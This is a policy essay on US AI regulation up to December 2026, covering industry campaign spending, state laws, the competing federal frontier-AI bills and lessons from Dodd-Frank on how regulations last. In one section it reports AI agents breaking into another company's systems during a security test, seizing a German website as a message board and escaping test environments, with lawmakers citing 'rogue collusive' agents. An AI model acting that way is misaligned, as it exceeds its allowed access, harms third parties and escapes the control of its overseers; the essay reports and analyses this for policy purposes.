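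The argument for regulating AI nationally rather than state by state is strongest for emergency orders and tests that use classified information. It is weaker for published safety plans, because one document can usually satisfy several states. It was weakest in 2025, when the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

### What the timing rules out

A network can't have influenced decisions made before anyone knew it would exist. The table applies that test to the main decisions through July 2026.

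| Decision | Date | Effect on developers' duties | Could Leading the Future explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | September 2024 | Blocked strict duties | No, it did not exist |
| New York legislature passes RAISE | June 2025 | Approved new duties | No, it did not exist |
| Senate removes the moratorium | July 2025 | Preserved state duties | No, it did not exist |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | September 2025 | Added disclosure duties | No, this went against its aims |
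| Preemption fails again in Congress | December 2025 | Preserved state duties | No, this went against its aims |
| Trump's executive order | December 2025 | Threatened state duties | Possibly, but Trump already held this view |
| Hochul cuts back RAISE | December 2025 | Reduced duties before they took effect | Possibly |
| White House framework | March 2026 | Sought to override state duties | Possibly, but it continued existing policy |
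| Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | By early June 2026 | Approved new duties | No, this went against its aims |
| FRONTIER Act introduced | July 2026 | Would add federal duties and limit state ones | Partly, since it included preemption |

Leading the Future had spent money in Illinois's congressional primaries that March, but any fear this caused among state legislators was not enough to stop SB 315. They may have thought that a group focused on Congress was unlikely to spend against them, although its attack on Bores had shown that it would punish someone for work done in a state legislature.

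The test can't detect bills that legislators decided not to write, or a stronger version of SB 315 that sponsors might have proposed without the threat. It also doesn't rule out influence from the industry's money in general, because some of the network's donors had been giving to politicians for years before 2025.

Safety-aligned spending by Public First likewise can't have secured the Senate's rejection of the moratorium or the California and New York laws, because the group did not exist yet.

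### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In September, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but "kept it under wraps". Congress did little at first. The Senate was in recess until September 14, and Veronica Irwin wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that lawmakers were focused on other things.

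Some lawmakers soon cited the incidents as a reason to act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He supported requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff may have held this view before the incidents, since he wrote that he had been studying AI for four years, but the agents' attack on another company let him cite an actual event instead of a forecast.

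By mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. A duty of care resembles the central requirement of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that agreement was hard to reach.

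Many Democrats were already rejecting preemption before the election. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California previewed their own bill at a conference around the start of October, and both said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause. The next week, Cantwell published a framework that called for constant oversight of frontier models and did not discuss preemption (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had proposed her bill without going through them.

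These lawmakers opposed Leading the Future's main demand a month before the election, while the network still had money to attack them. That is evidence that the threat of attack did not broadly deter Democrats, although Beyer and Jacobs may have held seats too safe for them to worry. Some Republicans were also moving toward regulation, including Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act and said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

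Meanwhile, companies were lobbying over the details. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are under existing law. A company can therefore fund the safety-aligned side's advocacy while asking lawmakers for milder rules, and donation records would show only the funding.

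### The bills after the election

Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers. It would set minimum federal standards that states could exceed. The revision also added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build a more powerful successor without human help, to the risks the bill covers. Obernolte, her Republican partner, was no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking.

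Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act the same day. Jacobs said companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said the proposal left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A discussion draft followed in early December, and Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3.

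*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Who checks the models or companies | Main power over releases | Stronger state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Temporary suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Barred new ones in the areas it covered | Both parties |
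| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Allowed | Trahan (D) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release | Allowed | Schiff (D) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and Commerce can block release | Allowed | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |

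The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose agents broke into another firm's systems could have to pay for the damage. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's duties would not start for 18 months, which they considered its biggest problem.

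Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The administration had begun the year asking for light regulation, but by the end of it was informally supervising companies. A later president could drop these practices without a vote.

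The incidents explain the contents of the new bills better than the election does, since the sponsors cited the incidents and wrote rules about models escaping human control. The election better explains why Trahan dropped preemption, because her new majority would include many Democrats who disliked it. Dropping it seems to have lost her Obernolte's support, though Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican would accept a federal floor.

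Voters' views may have given politicians another push. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers an important factor in how they voted. Earlier surveys that asked people to rank issues had put AI far below living costs, and people asked about one issue at a time often say it mattered. Lawmakers may still act on the exit poll result because they have to guess what voters will punish next time.

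### California returns to stronger rules

On November 18, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended that California gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. It also proposed independent monitors for AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

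In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that required companies to be able to shut down their own models. Two years later, his administration was promoting a plan that would let the state order a shutdown. Presidential ambition could explain both positions if it first made him careful with technology companies and later made him responsive to worried voters. An explanation that fits opposite decisions is weak unless something else changed between them. In this case, the incidents and the spread of public hostility to AI had changed the circumstances a great deal.

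On December 7, California lawmakers introduced bills calling for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator presented a bill to slow AI development by setting what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called "speed limits". The industry's objection that one state would be regulating the whole country is stronger against these bills than against SB 53, because a company can't easily slow its research in California alone.

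### The outgoing Congress

Some Democrats feared that Republicans would pass a preemptive law before losing control in January 2027, but they had not done so by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as still pending in the House committees that received it when it was introduced. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were a long way from agreeing on a possible Senate compromise. The main AI fight over the year-end defense bill concerned exports of advanced chips to China.

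Any bill still pending on January 3 will expire. Democrats will then have 56 Senate seats, so a frontier AI bill will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, as well as Trump's signature. Democrats have also not settled who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become House speaker, has left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

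## What makes a regulation last, and how AI rules compare

Any federal AI law passed in 2027 will come under a new president in January 2029. Research on earlier laws suggests that a law is safest when businesses have made investments that depend on it, and most at risk when the party that passed it loses power. Companies have little reason to attack the state AI laws, which require little of them, but a legislature could weaken those laws with a simple majority vote. The federal bills, if passed, would be harder to repeal, though a hostile administration could stop enforcing them.

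### What happens to laws after they pass

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared what happened to several major American reforms after they passed. Like AI safety rules, the reforms promised benefits to the general public and imposed losses on organized interests.

In 1986 Congress closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. It later raised rates and added new breaks. The same committees and lobbyists still ran tax policy, and no organized group gained enough from a simpler tax code to defend it. The airline deregulation that Congress passed in 1978 lasted. The agency that had controlled fares closed at the end of 1984, new airlines entered the market, and older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Restoring the old rules would have meant recreating the agency and undoing those investments.

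Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they break up old institutions and lead businesses to invest in ways that depend on the new policy, though a few cases can't show how much each factor matters. Airline deregulation had the advantage of opening a market, which created new companies that owed their existence to it. A law requiring AI safety tests creates no such companies, except perhaps the ones that do the testing.

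In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan followed major federal laws from the second half of the twentieth century and estimated what affected the chance that Congress would amend each one in a given year. Congress was more likely to amend long, complicated laws and those it had passed under divided government, when no single party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. One explanation is that a compromise leaves both parties with provisions they would like to change.

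A federal AI law passed in 2027 would fit this description, since Democrats will control Congress while a Republican is president. But amendments can also strengthen a law, so frequent amendments don't always mean it is being weakened.

*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked the federal domestic programs that Congress created from 1971 to 2003. It found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected the size and survival of those programs. A program was at greater risk the more the current Congress differed from the one that had created it.

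Most of those programs existed to spend money, so cutting off the money ended them. But a regulation can remain law for years while nobody enforces it, and a count of repeals would not include it.

### How opponents weakened Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis, with three Republican votes in each chamber. The law imposed tougher supervision on large banks, moved much of the trade in derivatives into central clearinghouses, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Many Republicans promised to repeal it. They never did, but they and the banks weakened it piece by piece, sometimes with help from Democrats.

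In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a rule that would have kept certain derivatives out of banks with insured deposits. It attached the repeal to a spending bill that had to pass to keep the government open. A broader rollback followed in May 2018. It raised the threshold at which Dodd-Frank's tougher standards automatically applied to banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some standards to banks above $100 billion.

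In the Senate, 17 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the 2018 law. Several of them were running for reelection that year in states Trump had won. They may have feared bank money, but a vote to help smaller banks also suited a Democrat who wanted to look independent. Every state also has local bankers who can call their senator.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, above the old threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the 2018 law and the Fed's choices in applying it had weakened supervision. The review also blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors, so stricter rules might not have prevented the failure.

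Appointments did more damage to the CFPB. In November 2017 Trump made Mick Mulvaney, who had supported abolishing the bureau, its acting director. Mulvaney soon requested no new money for one quarter. In 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the staff to stop most of their work.

The bureau's funding had seemed secure because it comes from the Federal Reserve, not annual budgets. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But the July 2025 tax and spending law, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate, lowered the cap on that funding from 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Dodd-Frank gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission authority over most of the market in swaps, a type of derivative, but the commission has always depended on Congress for money each year. For 2014 it asked for $315 million and got $215 million.

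Some of the law never took effect. Congress gave regulators until 2011 to write a rule banning bankers' pay that encourages excessive risk, but they still had not finished it more than a decade later.

The parts of Dodd-Frank that lasted best were those that banks had built into their business. Central clearing and stress tests for the largest banks both survived. The House passed a much wider rollback in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The biggest banks, which had already spent heavily to comply, showed little interest in full repeal.

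### Seven tests for AI rules

The research and the history of Dodd-Frank suggest seven questions to ask about an AI law. The table applies them to the California and New York laws and to the three main federal bills of December 2026.

| Test | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an organized group gain from keeping it? | Advocacy groups, but few businesses | Advocacy groups, but few businesses | Outside verifiers would gain under MONITOR and FRONTIER |
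| Have companies already paid to comply? | Yes, since January 2026 | Partly, because SB 53 is similar | Only where duties match state laws |
| Do both parties support it? | Democrats control the legislature | Democrats control the legislature | One Republican sponsor, on SAFE AI |
| Is its funding secure? | No, it depends on the state budget | Somewhat, because the regulator usually charges the firms it oversees | No, Commerce relies mainly on annual budgets |
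| Can an agency enforce it? | The attorney general can sue, but technical capacity is limited | A new state office will oversee developers | A new regulator would have to be built |
| How hard is it to amend? | Simple majority and the governor | Simple majority and the governor | 60 Senate votes, except through budget bills |
| Is federal law a minimum or a maximum? | Undecided | Undecided | A minimum |

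Past compliance costs protect a law only if companies can't get the money back. Suppose a developer spends $10 million to set up a reporting system and $2 million a year to run it (both figures are invented). Blocking the law would have saved $20 million over five years, but repealing it once the system is running would save only $10 million over the next five. Developers have already paid most of the setup costs of SB 53. Those costs are small for such large companies, so developers have little reason either to fight the law or to defend it.

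Similar laws in other states also help a regulation last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) noted that SB 53 had already inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that persuaded one of the three states to repeal its law would save little while the other two laws remained. But Congress could override all three with a single act, just as state preemption spared tobacco companies from fighting local laws one by one.

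Enforcement is SB 53's weakest point. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, and the state is supposed to check what they disclose. Ziosi concluded in a study that California still had to get better at evaluating models and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. Few people have the necessary skills, and the companies want to hire them too. One person who wrote or advised on the study has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

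Organized groups would defend a federal law. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), and its signers ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. But these groups have no revenue at stake, and many also work on other issues. The revised FRONTIER Act does not include the binding safety standards they asked for.

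MONITOR and FRONTIER would require the services of outside verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to lobby against repeal, as Texas's wind industry did when it defended clean energy rules. SAFE AI, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest bill, is weaker on this test because it would rely on government evaluators, who may be more independent but can't hire lobbyists. However, outside verifiers might prefer lenient enforcement if developers choose and pay them.

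SAFE AI's timetable is a bigger problem. If the draft became law in March 2027, most duties would not take effect until September 2028 because of its 18-month delay. That is four months before a new president takes office, so companies could wait to see who won before investing much in compliance. By the inauguration, only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would have been in effect for long.

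The federal bills would also leave many decisions to the Commerce Department. The rules would therefore be easier to update as models change than a law such as Proposition 22, which requires a seven-eighths vote to amend. But a secretary who opposed the rules could relax them without a vote in Congress.

Making federal law a minimum provides some protection if a later president stops enforcing it. When the CFPB stopped most of its work in 2025, state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection laws. If Congress made its AI rules a maximum, states could not fill such a gap.

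### Forecasts of a federal law in 2027

The morning after the election, Hashim forecast that Congress would pass a strong AI law in early 2027. He expected it to set strict safety standards, require companies to have their most powerful models tested and approved, and override fewer state rules than July's FRONTIER Act would have. He reasoned that Democrats would need few Republican votes, that Republicans would feel freer to defy Trump after such a heavy loss, and that companies would soften their opposition in case a Democrat won the presidency in 2028.

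The three bills released since then fit his forecast about the law's content fairly well. They are weaker evidence about timing, because sponsors can publish a bill without the votes to pass it. There is some Republican support. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

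Trump could still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate, compared with the four needed to overcome a filibuster. In the House, it would take 29 Republican votes if Democrats hold 261 seats, the top of Hashim's early estimate.

Hashim thought Trump might sign because he hates losing and could turn against the advisers who had steered him. Early in 2026, Leicht had already argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that vetoing a rare agreement in Congress would be a liability for Vice President JD Vance, who is likely to run for president. Both reasons are plausible, but Trump also has a reason to refuse. His administration already supervises frontier developers informally, and he could no longer change their duties at will if a law set them.

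Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, is more doubtful. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Newton warned that Congress could repeat its failure on social media, which it debated for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation. Judges and juries ended up regulating the platforms. He also argued that regulating AI is harder than banning data centers, which companies can build elsewhere.

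Congress's record in 2026 supports him. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Courts are also becoming involved. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, modeling their suit on a case against Meta. But Republicans controlled the House schedule in 2026, so the stalled bills are weaker evidence of what Democrats will do. Lawmakers have also learned from the earlier failure. Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, cited social media as a mistake Congress must not repeat.

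Leicht expected a brief opportunity for a deal after the new Congress met, ending around late 2027 as presidential candidates began to campaign. Candidates who want to run on an issue gain more from a dispute than from a deal. He also warned that lawmakers eager to do something might accept broad preemption in exchange for narrow rules on current harms. His forecasts have been accurate so far: he expected deadlock before the midterms and thought Alex Bores would probably lose. But he assumed that majorities would stay thin. With 261 seats, House Democrats could lose 43 of their own votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, they would need another Republican vote for every Democrat who defects.

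Democrats have already divided over AI. When Democrat Lori Trahan released her first draft with Jay Obernolte in June, other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework has a wider aim than the frontier bills. It covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A broad bill might attract more supporters or fail because of arguments over jobs, children and data centers. Don Beyer, a sponsor of SAFE AI, seems to have tried to avoid one source of conflict by consulting the committees responsible, according to Sara Jacobs's office.

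McGuire forecast in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He argued that the longer Congress delays, the more likely it is to pass a hasty law in response to a crisis, one that neither protects people nor keeps American companies competitive. A law passed in response to a crisis can last, as parts of Dodd-Frank did, but Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that Congress would later amend a complicated one.

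| Forecast or warning | Held by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a law stronger than July's FRONTIER Act in early 2027 | Hashim | No such law by summer 2027, or one without mandatory testing |
| Congress could fail on AI as it did on social media | Newton | A law with binding duties for developers before the 2028 election |
| The chance to legislate ends around late 2027 | Leicht | A major AI law passing during the 2028 primaries |
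| AI is the top issue in the 2028 presidential election | McGuire | Voters ranking the economy or another issue well above AI |

### How campaign money could matter before 2028

AI companies, executives and investors on both sides gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The watchdog group argues that such spending can decide whether an officeholder backs a bill, but the research on contributions doesn't support a claim that strong.

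The donations are still small compared with what the companies have at stake. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) linked a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares to the midterms. If fear of regulation caused even 1 percent of that fall, it cost shareholders $25 billion, nearly 140 times what the donors had given. Investors may have worried more about data centers than about frontier rules, but the companies can afford to spend far more in 2028 if they think the spending works.

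In a Transformer article summarized by Hashim and colleagues, Veronica Irwin forecasts that AI money in the 2028 elections will far exceed the amount spent in the midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026, so a similar total in 2028, including the presidential race, would show that she was wrong.

A bigger fund in 2028 would do little to stop a bill in early 2027. Leading the Future's fundraising had stalled before the election, and lawmakers who vote on a bill in the spring will not face a primary for about a year. If fear of election spending affects their votes, it should affect them least in the spring and more as the primaries approach. This is another reason to expect only a short period in which a bill can pass easily, even if Leicht is wrong about candidates' incentives. The threat will have recovered if a network announces a large new fund and lawmakers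 who mildly support the bills then stop speaking up for them.

Safety-aligned groups could help a law pass by defending its supporters, but they could also make a compromise harder if Democrats fear that the groups will attack them for accepting the terms Trump demands. The groups are also less certain than the companies to keep spending after a law passes. Their donors may move on to other causes once they have won new rules, while the companies would go on paying lobbyists to change the details.

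Hashim and Irwin forecast in October that Leading the Future would return with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. Acceleration-aligned groups had put about 63 percent of their party spending behind Republicans by late October 2026. If that share stays about the same through the 2028 primaries, the forecast will look wrong.

Partisan spending could help a law pass but make it less likely to last. Democrats who expect the industry to fund their opponents anyway have less to lose by regulating it. Republicans who depend on that money would have more reason to repeal the law once they regained power. Berry, Burden and Howell's findings suggest that programs are already most at risk when party control changes. If the industry kept funding both parties, a law would be harder to pass in 2027, but fewer Republicans might be committed to repealing it in 2029.

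Companies may also decide to accept regulation. Hashim forecast that they would tone down their opposition, and Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". They can easily support published safety plans and incident reports because state laws already require both. A better test of their attitude is their position on duties they do not yet meet, such as SAFE AI's liability for what their models do or its limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

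A law that companies like could be both weak and durable. Hashim warned that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October could forestall stronger rules later. Lawmakers who had just passed an AI law might feel they had dealt with the problem, and companies that already complied would have little reason to seek its repeal. Disclosure duties are therefore the part of any federal law most likely to survive a change of president. Companies would have reason to keep opposing liability and limits on capabilities, which would cost them much more each year.
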